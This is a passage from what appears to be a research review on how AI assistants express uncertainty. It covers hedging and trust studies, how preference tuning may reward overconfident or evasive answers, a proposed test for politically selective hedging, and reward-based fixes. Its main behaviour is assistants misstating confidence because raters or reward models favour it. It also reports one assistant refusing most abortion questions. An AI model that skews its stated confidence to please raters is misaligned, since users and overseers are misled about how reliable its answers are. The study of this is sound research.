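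The results also held outside the laboratory. The BBC News website showed readers different versions of a live article about unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered questions about it. Those who saw the rate given as an estimated 3.9% ("between 3.7% and 4.1%") thought it slightly less certain than other readers did, but trusted the number, the statisticians and the journalist just as much.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test early in the COVID-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% slightly reduced trust in the number and had no effect on trust in its source. A second study, of 2,309 people in the United Kingdom, found a similarly small effect for current and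 predicted deaths. Stating uncertainty without giving a range could reduce trust in both the numbers and their source.

Averages can hide a minority who react badly to expressed uncertainty. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research on environmental risks in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

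### Error ranges and disagreement among experts

Gustafson and Rice reviewed 68 experiments with 38,947 participants and sorted the uncertainty they studied into four types. Technical uncertainty is an error range or a probability. Consensus uncertainty is disagreement among experts or within the evidence. The other two are known gaps in knowledge and the general possibility that later research will change what scientists think.

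This sorting explained results that had looked contradictory. Most of the negative effects came from experiments that described disagreement, while technical uncertainty mostly had positive effects or none. Gustafson and Rice overstate the contrast when they write that technical uncertainty never had a negative effect and disagreement never had a positive one. Their table includes a 1995 publication in which giving a range increased trust but reduced perceived expertise, and a 2006 experiment in which disagreement about electromagnetic fields improved people's view of the state of scientific knowledge. Many of the experiments were also small.

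Seventeen of the 48 publications reported a negative effect of disagreement among scientists. In ten of these, people thought scientists were less certain, which is a reasonable conclusion if they disagree. Only four found a loss of credibility, although some did not measure it. Reporting a dispute seems to weaken belief in the claim more reliably than it harms the credibility of whoever reports it.

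An assistant can hedge misleadingly on politically disputed claims and probably lose little credibility. If a user asks whether human activity is causing global warming, the answer "Experts disagree" might please sceptical users, but it would lead readers to underestimate how certain climate scientists are. Giving a range for how much of the warming is due to human activity would express real uncertainty without suggesting that the cause is in dispute. When experts really are divided, readers are right to become less sure on hearing about the disagreement.

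Disagreement can also divide readers further. In one experiment that Gustafson and Rice describe, a report of scientific disagreement about vaccine safety made supporters of vaccines more supportive and opponents less so. In another, higher levels of expert agreement on environmental policy increased support among people who trusted scientists and reduced it among those who didn't. Technical uncertainty can divide readers too, because people tend to interpret ranges about climate change and gun control in the way that suits their worldview. But it can also help with a sceptical audience. Numerical uncertainty in a message about climate change affected Republicans more than Democrats, and the significant effects were positive.

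### When a confident speaker turns out to be wrong

Confident speakers can lose credibility once people discover they made a mistake. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues showed this with two experiments on courtroom testimony in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). In the second, 103 people judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident, one confidently and the other hesitantly. According to The Psychologist, people at first found the confident witness more credible, but they found the hesitant one more credible after learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day.

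Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested whether this reversal depends on learning the truth. In their second study, 377 people, mostly students, guessed the weights of five strangers from photographs. After each guess, a fictional adviser gave a ten-pound range and a confidence level, and the participant could revise the guess. Judging by the first study, which used the same task, confident advisers claimed about 95% confidence on average and hesitant ones about 30%. The adviser was either right every time or wrong every time, whatever the stated confidence.

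Some participants learned after each photograph how accurate the adviser had been, and others never did. The table gives average credibility ratings out of 5. Without feedback, accuracy made no significant difference to the ratings, so the last column gives one average for all confident advisers and one for all hesitant ones.

| Adviser | Participants learned the truth | Participants never learned it |
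|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 4.41 | 3.54 |
| Hesitant and right | 4.27 | 3.20 |
| Hesitant and wrong | 2.98 | 3.20 |
| Confident and wrong | 2.39 | 3.54 |

When participants got no feedback, confidence helped advisers whether they were right or wrong. These participants also moved 93% of the way from their own guess to a confident adviser's answer, but only 60% of the way to a hesitant one's. Among participants who got feedback, confidence hurt advisers who were wrong and made almost no difference to those who were right.

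Price and Stone's students preferred the overconfident adviser even though the advisers had equal records. Sah and colleagues suspect that the students found it harder to judge calibration than Tenney's participants did. Keeping track of 24 stocks and two sets of probabilities is much harder than noticing that a witness was sure and wrong about one event. To judge calibration, people therefore need feedback that is easy to interpret as well as available.

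### Hedged answers from an AI system

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 Americans answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most had help from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on four of the questions. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The answers were otherwise the same. Participants could also click on sources or search the internet.

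| Measure | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Gave the right answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Wanted to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | not applicable |
| Thought it trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | not applicable |

First-person hedges made people less willing to use the system, although they didn't think it significantly less trustworthy. The same hedges made people significantly more accurate. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on any of the four measures compared with no hedges.

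Accuracy rose even though Kim and colleagues attached the hedges at random, so they carried no information about which answers were wrong. The hedges seem to have worked by making people rely less on the AI. When it was wrong, people found the right answer 52% of the time if it had hedged in the first person and 44% if it hadn't. When it was right, the hedge reduced their accuracy from 92% to 89%. People would gain less from such caution if the AI were right more than half the time, and more if its hedges tracked its errors.

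Participants' explanations suggest why the two kinds of hedge had different effects. About 21% of those who saw "I'm not sure" attributed the uncertainty to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw "It's not clear". The second group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. A developer who trained an assistant to make users want to return would therefore have a reason to remove "I'm not sure" but little reason to remove "It's not clear", even though the first did more to protect people from errors. After RLHF, Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant similarly admitted ignorance less often and gave vague qualifications more often.

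How much people rely on an AI also depends on the strength of the hedge. In Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, players relied on the AI 84% of the time when it opened with "It's most likely", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". This broadly fits Gaertig and Simmons' finding that people accept "more likely" but not "not sure". However, looking up the answer instead is a sensible response to doubt and doesn't show that players thought less of the AI.

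Both experiments used medical and trivia questions with agreed answers. On a political question, "It's not clear" might seem fair to a user who doubts the claim and evasive to one who accepts it.

### What raters don't find out

A rater in preference tuning usually compares two answers once, without learning which was right. Unless raters already know the subject or look it up, they are in the same position as Sah and colleagues' participants who got no feedback. An error that would have made a confident answer less credible may emerge only when a user acts on the answer, after the comparison is already in the training data.

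Raters can often check an answer, but confidence may discourage them from doing so. Sah and colleagues let a third group of participants buy feedback on each photograph for one lottery ticket, when each photograph could earn them at most two. Of those with a hesitant adviser, 53% bought feedback at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. If raters behave similarly, they will miss confident errors more often than hesitant ones.

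The credibility ratings give a rough idea of what this does to the reward. Let p be the share of an adviser's answers that are right. If people learn the truth, the average ratings are

confident adviser = 4.41p + 2.39(1 − p)

hesitant adviser = 4.27p + 2.98(1 − p)

When raters learn whether the advice was right, a confident adviser scores higher than a hesitant one only if both are right more than about 81% of the time. With the first study's ratings, that threshold is about 65%. When raters don't learn who was right, the confident adviser scores 3.54 and the hesitant one 3.20 at every level of accuracy. Raters who learned the truth would therefore reward confidence on well-supported claims and hedging on doubtful ones, while raters who never learned it would reward confidence on both.

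Political claims complicate this because many raters already have a firm opinion and may treat it as the truth. A plain statement of a claim looks like a confident error to a rater who is sure the claim is false. Suppose half the raters believe a claim and half reject it, and each group judges the answer as if it had received feedback. Then p becomes the share of raters who believe the claim, and the hesitant answer scores higher, about 3.6 to 3.4. On an obscure chemistry question, where the same raters have no opinion, the confident answer scores higher, 3.54 to 3.20.

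This is the two-camp mechanism with measured ratings instead of invented ones, and it means both views of tuning could be partly right. Raters would make an assistant too confident where they can't judge the answer and too hesitant where they disagree about it. When raters have firm opinions about a claim, confidence would earn better ratings than hedging once about 81% of them accepted the claim, regardless of the evidence for it.

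The figures come from guesses about strangers' weights, and an adviser who claims 30% confidence is far more hesitant than an assistant that writes "probably". In the second study, the difference between confident and hesitant advisers who were right was also not statistically significant. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than the threshold, and it depends on assuming that people react to a claim that contradicts their opinion as they would to a proven mistake.

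## How confident an assistant should be on a disputed claim, and how to test for distortion

To judge whether a hedge is excessive, researchers need a standard for warranted confidence, meaning the confidence that the available evidence supports. They can't rely on raters with firm opinions, because those opinions affect whether a hedge seems fair or evasive. People disagree about the effects of tuning partly because they use different standards. Those who find assistants overconfident usually compare stated confidence with results on quizzes and exams, which have an answer key, while those who find assistants evasive usually compare political answers with expert opinion.

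### Five possible standards

Experts agree that human activity caused most recent warming, but they still dispute whether a 15-dollar minimum wage would reduce employment in a particular state. These two familiar claims illustrate how the candidates differ.

| Standard | Human-caused warming | Minimum wage reduces employment |
|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | Near-unanimous agreement | Divided answers |
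| IPCC rating | Very strong support | No rating |
| Fact-checker's verdict | A clear "true" | Depends on how a politician worded the claim |
| Resolved forecast | Checks predictions that follow from the claim | Shows later employment, but not what it would have been without the law |
| Model's internal confidence | Whatever the model learned, right or wrong | Whatever the model learned, right or wrong |

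Expert surveys separate the two claims well, but the share of experts who agree with a claim is not the probability that it is true. Suppose 100 economists each think a claim is 55% likely. If they can answer only yes or no, all 100 could say yes, and an assistant that matched its confidence to that result would sound certain of a claim that every expert considers only slightly more likely than not. Asking the economists for probabilities avoids this. The organisers still have to decide who counts as an expert, and experts who rely on the same flawed studies can all be wrong.

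The IPCC rates many of its findings from very low to very high confidence, on a separate scale from its probability phrases such as "likely". Each rating reflects the amount and quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) ran an early test of language models against this standard in *ClimateX*. They collected 8,094 rated statements from the IPCC's 2021 and 2022 reports, and in June 2023 they asked three models to guess the ratings of 300 of them. OpenAI's GPT-4 was right 47% of the time after seeing four worked examples, compared with 36% for three non-experts. All three models rated the low- and medium-confidence statements too highly.

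Lacombe and colleagues emphasise this overconfidence, but their figures also imply that GPT-4 underestimated scientists' confidence in the strongest findings. They scored the ratings from 0 (low) to 3 (very high). Without worked examples, GPT-4's average was only 0.04 too high, but its guesses rose by just 0.22 for each one-point rise in the scientists' actual rating. This implies average guesses of roughly 1.2 for low-confidence statements, which should have scored 0, and 1.9 for very-high-confidence ones, which should have scored 3. However, the models were guessing how sure the scientists were, so the test doesn't show how firmly they would have worded the same claims in an ordinary answer.

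The IPCC's confidence ratings are limited as a standard because they don't correspond to particular probabilities and cover only climate. They could still help researchers match politically charged claims with neutral ones. For example, a statement about the human share of warming might have the same rating as one about the chemistry of seawater.

Fact-checkers cover many more political subjects, but they grade how accurate a statement is, not how likely it is to be true. "Half True" means that a claim has both true and false parts, and a reader can be certain of that, so an assistant would be wrong to treat the verdict as 50% confidence. Fact-checkers also choose claims that public figures have made and that seem worth checking, so there is no comparable collection of verdicts on neutral claims.

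Anyone can check a forecast after its deadline by seeing whether the event happened. One outcome can't show that a forecast of 70% was wrong, but across hundreds of forecasts made at 70%, about 70% of the events should happen. Forecasts are less useful for testing claims about causes. If employment in a state falls after its minimum wage rises, a recession may be the cause. The claim that humans are causing global warming won't be settled on a particular date either, although predictions based on it will be.

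The model's internal confidence is the easiest standard to apply to any subject. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) estimates what a model believes about a political fact by asking six direct questions and counting the correct answers. Zero or one counts as a false belief, two or three as a weak belief or no belief, and four or five as a moderate belief. This can show whether an assistant that accepts a user's false assumption believes the correct fact, but not how sure the assistant should be, because a model with a false belief would meet the standard by stating it firmly. The standard would also change if tuning changed the model's internal confidence.

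For most disputed empirical claims, probability estimates from a broad group of relevant experts are the best available standard for judging an assistant's confidence. Researchers should also measure the model's internal confidence separately, to find out whether tuning changed that confidence or only how the model words its answers.

### Whether public dispute should lower confidence

None of these standards includes public opinion. The case for leaving it out follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose the science alone puts human-caused warming at 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, and a poll then shows that half the population doubts it:

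new odds = old odds × (chance of this much doubt if the claim is true / chance of this much doubt if it is false)

If party loyalty would produce the same doubt whether the claim is true or false, the fraction is 1 and the probability stays at 99%. Even if that much doubt were twice as likely when the claim is false, the odds would fall only to 99 to 2, a probability of 98%. Public doubt deserves more weight where ordinary people have evidence that experts lack, for example about whether a local bus service has got worse.

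The usual reply is that an assistant serving millions of people has reasons for restraint that a single expert doesn't have. If it is wrong, it repeats the same mistake to everyone who asks, possibly just before an election. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that around 13% of eligible British voters may have used conversational AI to inform their choices. The same research found that using it increased their political knowledge about as much as searching the web did, so the influence isn't necessarily harmful.

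This reply concerns the cost of errors and gives no reason to think the claim less likely. In the earlier example based on OpenAI's ranking of outcomes, a plain wrong answer cost 16 points and a plain statement was the best choice above 80%. Suppose the cost rises to 40 for an answer about politics because so many voters will read it. Then

plain answer = 10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40

A hedged answer still scores 16p − 8, so a plain statement is best only when p is above about 94%. At 99% confidence, the assistant should still say plainly that humans are causing global warming. At 85%, it should hedge on a political claim but not on a neutral one with equally strong evidence.

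Restraint can therefore justify some selective hedging, but only on claims that fall short of near certainty, and a hedge on a claim that is 85% likely should still convey 85%, not 60%. But an assistant that makes a well-supported vaccine claim sound doubtful also repeats that mistake to millions of people. If correct but hedged answers scored lower for this reason, the threshold for stating a claim plainly would fall again.

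### A test for distortion

To find out whether preference tuning causes selective hedging, researchers need pairs of political and neutral claims with the same warranted confidence. They also need the same model before and after tuning. They would put each claim to both versions and record how confident the answers sound. The result is a difference in differences:

D = (tuned − untuned confidence on political claims) − (tuned − untuned confidence on neutral claims)

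Subtracting the untuned model's confidence removes any gap between disputed and neutral claims that existed before tuning, for example because the training text discusses politics more cautiously than chemistry. Subtracting the change on neutral claims removes any general shift in tone.

In an invented example, the warranted confidence is 0.85 for every claim.

| Claims | Before tuning | After tuning | Change | Error after tuning |
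|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.80 | 0.95 | +0.15 | 0.10 too confident |
| Political | 0.78 | 0.65 | −0.13 | 0.20 too cautious |

D = −0.13 − 0.15 = −0.28

Here, tuning made the model overstate neutral claims by 0.10 and understate political ones by 0.20. It widened the gap between the two kinds of claim from 0.02 to 0.30.

Researchers can't tell from D alone whether tuning did any harm. If confidence had risen from 0.72 to 0.85 on neutral claims and fallen from 1.00 to 0.85 on political ones, D would also be −0.28, but tuning would have corrected both errors. If confidence had risen from 0.85 to 0.95 on both kinds of claim, D would be zero even though the model had become overconfident on both. Researchers therefore have to report the errors alongside D.

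If tuning makes assistants too confident on every subject, confidence should rise on both kinds of claim and D should be near zero. If tuning makes them evasive on politics, D should be clearly negative. If the effect depends on the model and the user, D should vary widely across models and users, even if it averages out to zero. D could also be negative if developers' rules and tests cause the distortion, so testing that explanation would require changing the rules while keeping the raters the same.

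The number of pairs limits how small a D the test can detect. If D varied from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.4, 100 pairs would give a standard error of 0.04, which is easily small enough to detect a D of −0.28 but too large to detect one of −0.05. About half the political claims should be ones the left likes to hear and half ones the right likes, because otherwise it would be easy to miss an assistant that hedges on only one side's claims.

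### What could go wrong

A model can find one claim harder to judge than another even when the evidence for both is equally strong. GPT-4's guesses about IPCC ratings followed the real ones more closely for the report published before its training data ended than for the two published afterwards. With worked examples, its guesses rose by 0.45 for each step up in the real rating on the earlier report and by 0.30 on the later two. The reports also cover different topics, which may explain part of the gap. Political claims are often about recent events, so a model may know less about them than about chemistry.

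Subtraction removes this problem only if tuning affects easy and hard claims equally. But tuning might make a model sound surer mainly on claims it would otherwise have hedged, which are usually the hard ones. Researchers should therefore match paired claims on how often the untuned model gets them right as well as on the strength of the evidence.

Differences in starting confidence can reverse the sign of D. Suppose confidence rises from 0.60 to 0.80 on neutral claims and from 0.85 to 0.95 on political ones. D is 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10, which could be misread as growing caution about politics. Confidence on the political claims could not have risen by 0.20, because it can't exceed 1. Measured in odds, confidence rose from 1.5 to 4 on neutral claims, a factor of about 2.7, and from about 5.7 to 19 on political ones, a factor of about 3.4. On that scale, tuning raised confidence more on politics.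 Matching the untuned model's confidence within each pair largely avoids the problem.

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, found a related problem in tests of sycophancy. The study compared how often 106 models endorsed a user's choice after a neutral question and after a leading one ending in "right?". The leading version lowered agreement by 7 points on average with one wording of the neutral question, 17 with another, and only 1 with a third. The models were largely the same each time, but the baseline had changed. D subtracts two baselines, so researchers should repeat the test with several wordings and check that the result holds.

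Factual questions are also hard to separate from value questions. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) asked people to sort prompts into requests for writing help, information or an opinion. On prompts from real chat logs, their labels matched the intended ones almost perfectly for writing help (0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), but poorly for information (0.40) and opinion (0.27). They tended to mislabel requests for a value judgment, such as whether mass immigration is generally beneficial to the host country, as requests for information. If such questions got into the political half of a test, the tuned model might rightly decline to take a side, which would show up in D as a loss of confidence.

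Prompt wording can also create an apparent lean. Chalkidis compared questions made by inserting a phrase into a template with questions that a language model had written to resemble real ones. Answers were scored from −2 to +2, with negative scores on climate change favouring urgent action. GPT 5.4 mini's answers to supposedly neutral requests for information about climate change averaged −1.63 with the templates and −0.39 with the more natural questions. The template phrase, "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", seems to imply that a response is needed. Across 18 neutral settings, answers averaged 0.48 points from neutral with templates and 0.07 with natural questions. The scale measures political lean rather than confidence, but loaded wording could also bias D if a tuned model reacts to it more strongly than an untuned one.

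Base models pose a different problem because they continue text instead of answering questions. Ceron and colleagues tested OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on 239 policy statements at each stage of its training. They used 72 versions of each statement and collected 30 answers to each version. The base model leaned the same way as the model at later stages, but more weakly. They attribute base models' weak results to an inability to follow the instructions. A researcher could easily mistake the resulting inconsistency for doubt.

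A safer baseline is the version of the model that has been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference tuning. That version answers questions, and comparing it with the preference-tuned version isolates the effect of preference tuning. But supervised fine-tuning may already have taught the model to hedge on politics, so researchers should also report the base model's results.

An assistant that refuses to answer expresses no confidence, and the way a test scores refusals can change its results. In Timoneda's conversations, Claude refused 92% of the time on abortion and never on climate change. When Timoneda scored refusals as the midpoint of the scale instead of leaving them out, the measured effect of the user's politics on the Chinese model DeepSeek's answers about abortion fell from 1.53 to 0.36. For Google's Gemma on climate change, it rose from 0.20 to 0.69. In a test of confidence,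 if an assistant refuses 20% of political questions and answers the rest with 0.85 confidence, scoring each refusal as 0.5 gives an average of 0.78, while leaving refusals out gives 0.85 and hides them. It would be clearer to report the refusal rate separately.

### Counting hedge words or judging tone

Researchers can measure expressed confidence by counting specific words or by asking a judge how certain an answer sounds. Counting takes little effort and is easy to repeat. The word list in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes the hedges "might", "could", "perhaps", "probably" and "unclear". The count ignores a listed word if a negation such as "not" or "no" appears among the three words before it.

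Such rules still fail on ordinary sentences. "No good study suggests that vaccines could cause autism" is a firm denial, but the rule would count "could" as a hedge because "no" comes too early. "Experts are split on this" contains no listed word, so it would count as unhedged. These errors won't cancel out in D if political answers contain more denials and descriptions of disagreement, as they probably do.

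A judge can understand both sentences, but its own opinions may affect how it interprets them, and people often disagree about tone. In Liang and colleagues' study, the ten people who looked for weasel words barely agreed with one another. One solution is to ask readers with different political views what probability each answer conveys, without telling them which version of the model wrote it. Word counts could then be used to check their estimates.

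### Google DeepMind's hedging tests

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published a test that depends on both a word count and an assumed standard. The test appears in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which mainly addresses a statistical problem. When one AI system searches another for patterns of behaviour, it often reports patterns that later checks can't reproduce. The paper's method, DISCO, keeps the expected share of such false discoveries below a chosen limit, here 10%.

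One of the five tasks was to find subjects on which a model states contested claims without hedging. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash proposed subjects and wrote questions for GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. Each search used 600 questions. Suggested examples included whether seed oils cause inflammation and what mainly caused the Bronze Age collapse. A program marked an answer as unhedged if it contained no words from a list of hedges. If significantly more than 33% of the answers on a subject were unhedged, DISCO counted this as a discovery of overconfidence.

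DISCO found an average of 12 such patterns per search, and nearly all held up on 100 new questions. When Gemini instead based its proposals on GPT-4o mini's description of its own habits, fewer than one in eight held up. This is good evidence that a model's description of its own hedging can't replace a test.

It is weaker evidence that GPT-4o mini was overconfident, because that conclusion depends on the 33% threshold. The instructions base the threshold on the claim that a well-calibrated model should hedge on contested topics at least 67% of the time, but they don't derive it from expert opinion or the strength of the evidence. If the threshold were 50%, a subject on which 45% of answers lacked a hedge word would no longer count as a problem. The right rate must also vary by subject, since a question about seed oils may involve some claims that trials have largely settled and others that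 they haven't.

A long answer counted as hedged if it contained a single listed word, even if its main claim was much too strong. The task also had no matched set of settled claims and no earlier version of GPT-4o mini for comparison, so it could show on which subjects the model rarely used hedge words, but not whether preference tuning was responsible or whether politics made a difference.

### Open models that researchers could test

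Commercial developers rarely release the intermediate versions of their models, so outside researchers have to use open models. Parikh tested OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Tülu 3 8B, which each have a public version from every stage of training: the base model, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning with DPO, and a final stage of reinforcement learning. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning has only base and final versions. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) also lists earlier 7B and 13B OLMo models, AMD's Instella, and variants of Llama 3.1.

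These open models may not have the habits that people complain about in commercial assistants. Parikh found that many recent commercial models agree less when a user asks for confirmation with "right?", but detected no such effect in any version of the open models. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) looked for overuse of the phrase "rather than", which is common in text from several commercial models, and found it rare at every stage of Tülu 3 8B. Even if D were close to zero in OLMo or Tülu, preference tuning might still distort confidence in ChatGPT or Claude.

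OLMo 3's preference data also differ from the usual kind, in which human raters choose between answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the data include 125,000 pairs built with a rule of thumb, 125,000 judged by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and 10,000 based on longer conversations. A test on OLMo 3 would therefore provide little evidence about human raters' dislike of hedging. Very few of the examples are political. Ceron and colleagues classified only about 2.3% of the documents in the DPO data as leaning left or right. If tuning did make OLMo 3 more cautious about politics, the model might well have generalised much of that caution from other subjects.

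### Studies that have run part of the test

No study appears to have compared answers on matched claims from versions of a model before and after preference tuning. In the closest study, *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and tracked their answers to 550 political questions throughout training. The questions covered 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic, and its classifications agreed with the researchers' own on 92% of a sample of 100.

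Most of the change came from supervised fine-tuning. After a small Llama model was trained on real conversations with GPT-3.5, the neutral share of its answers on immigration rose by 38 points, mostly within the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of task-oriented examples, became only 1 point more neutral but 15 points more supportive of immigration. The researchers suggest that the first model picked up GPT-3.5's habit of giving neutral answers and refusals.

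Preference tuning then moved answers slightly in the other direction. The table shows how the neutral share changed under PPO (the usual algorithm for RLHF), DPO, and SimPO (a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting version).

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −5 points | −13 points | −10 points |
| Immigration | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| Climate change | −18 | −10 | −24 |

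Bhatia and colleagues consider these changes small and note that the chosen and rejected answers in standard preference data express nearly the same values. Still, all nine figures are negative, which counts against the view that preference tuning makes assistants evasive about politics. If these models are typical, the evasiveness is more likely to come from the example answers that models imitate during supervised fine-tuning.

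The result doesn't settle the matter, because the questions were about value judgments. An answer can take no side on immigration and still state every fact with the right confidence. Bhatia and colleagues also tested no neutral topics, so their figures supply only the political half of D, and those figures measure stance rather than confidence.

Other studies compare models before and after preference tuning without the political contrast. *Forward versus Backward* (2026) reports that a model flagged 67.8% of its own errors before DPO and about 45% afterwards. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested a Mistral model on 22,267 questions before and after several kinds of preference tuning, and reports that SimPO severely damaged its reliability. The Mistral model was already instruction-tuned, so the comparison measures the effect of further tuning.

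*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained two copies of a small Qwen model on the same data, one with supervised fine-tuning and the other with DPO. For DPO, the preferred answer was the correct one and the rejected answer was a wrong option or a blank, so raters' taste played no part. The DPO copy was still worse calibrated, so DPO itself can harm calibration. A full test would therefore need an extra copy of the model tuned on right and wrong answers in this way. If D were negative for the copy tuned on people's preferences but close to zero for the extra copy, the preferences would be the more likely cause.

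## Whether changing the reward changes the way assistants express uncertainty

Several groups have tried to correct overconfidence by changing the reward, and their results are evidence about what causes it. If researchers change only the reward and the assistant's expressed confidence changes too, the reward must influence that confidence. But the original reward may not have caused the overconfidence, because a new reward could reduce overconfidence that came from something else. The most useful experiments therefore train the same model with several rewards, including the one suspected of causing the problem.

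### Correcting the reward model

Reward models penalise hedges even when the answers are otherwise identical. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models answers with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. Adding the hedge to the right answer reduced their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. Zhou and colleagues only counted hedges in preference data, so the hedged answers could have lost because they were worse. This test rules out that explanation for reward models, but not for the people whose choices trained them.

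A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers before scoring it. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists separately for hedged and direct answers, then subtracted one average from the other to find a direction that represents hedging. They removed the component along that direction from each answer's list before the model scored it. The reward models then scored direct answers higher on questions they could judge correctly and hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong. Their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%, so the penalty for hedging had not made them more accurate.

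The correction can go too far. A similar correction for stated confidence raised the correlation between a reward model's preferred confidence level and the answer's correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Fein and colleagues also couldn't correct for sycophancy, since reducing agreement with users' mistakes caused other damage, such as less agreement with users who were right. They did not train assistants on the corrected rewards, so the effect on what assistants write is unknown.

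### PPO-M and PPO-C

Leng and colleagues did train assistants, using two methods that build on PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF. PPO-M corrects the reward model before training begins:

1. Take existing pairs of answers in which one is clearly better, and add an instruction to state a confidence score.
2. Attach a high score and a low score to each answer, which gives four versions.
3. Train the reward model to prefer the high score on the better answer and the low score on the worse one.
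4. Run RLHF with the corrected reward model.

If R is the reward model's score and σ converts a lead in score into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula, the third step minimises

−log σ(R(better, high) − R(better, low)) − log σ(R(worse, low) − R(worse, high))

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the confidence line from the answer, scores what remains, and compares that score with a running average of recent ones:

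new reward = score + 2 × (score − running average) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

Suppose the running average is 1.0. An answer that scores 1.5 gets a reward of 1.9 if the assistant states 90% confidence and 1.2 if it states 20%. An answer that scores 0.5 gets 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.8 at 20%. Neither method needs new ratings or an answer key.

Both methods added requests for confidence to some of the training prompts. Leng and colleagues also trained a version with the same prompts and the original reward model, to separate the effect of the prompts from that of the reward. The table gives calibration errors for Llama 3 8B when it answered directly.

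| Questions | Original reward, same prompts | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| Common sense | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.332 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |

The errors also decreased on counting and school mathematics, and on all six question sets for Mistral 7B. Since only the reward differed, this is good evidence that the reward affects stated confidence. Answer quality hardly changed. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of 10, Llama 3 got 8.00 with ordinary RLHF, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical requests, it got 14.6, 14.1 and 13.7.

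PPO-M and PPO-C mostly lowered the assistants' confidence in all their answers, and did not make them much better at recognising their own mistakes. On common-sense questions, accuracy stayed at about 77%, while average stated confidence, inferred from the figures, was nearly 100% with the original reward, 89% with PPO-M and 82% with PPO-C. On school mathematics answered without reasoning, average confidence was still about 91% with PPO-C, although only one answer in ten was right. Across the six sets of questions, the PPO-M and PPO-C versions of Llama 3 gave a right answer a higher confidence score than a wrong one between 49% and 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

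The PPO-C formula helps explain why. The reward changes in a straight line with stated confidence, so an assistant does best by stating 100% when its expected score is above the running average and 0% when it isn't. The formula doesn't reward an assistant for saying 70% when 70% is right. An independent test also found little benefit. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) reported calibration errors on trivia questions of 0.33 for PPO-M and 0.36 for PPO-C, compared with 0.35 for an ordinary Llama 3 assistant.

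### Why a squared penalty rewards honesty

A proper scoring rule solves the problem of extremes, because a speaker gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. The Brier score is one example. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the assistant states confidence c. The penalty is (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong, so on average

expected penalty = p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

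The assistant can't change the second term by choosing a different c. The first term is never negative, and it is zero only when c equals p. With p = 0.7:

| Stated confidence | (c − p)² | p(1 − p) | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Squaring the error is essential. Suppose the penalty were the distance between c and the outcome, and the assistant had a 70% chance of being right. Its average penalty would be 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for stating 0.7, but 0.30 for stating 1.0. An assistant trained that way would learn to claim certainty whenever it was more than 50% sure.

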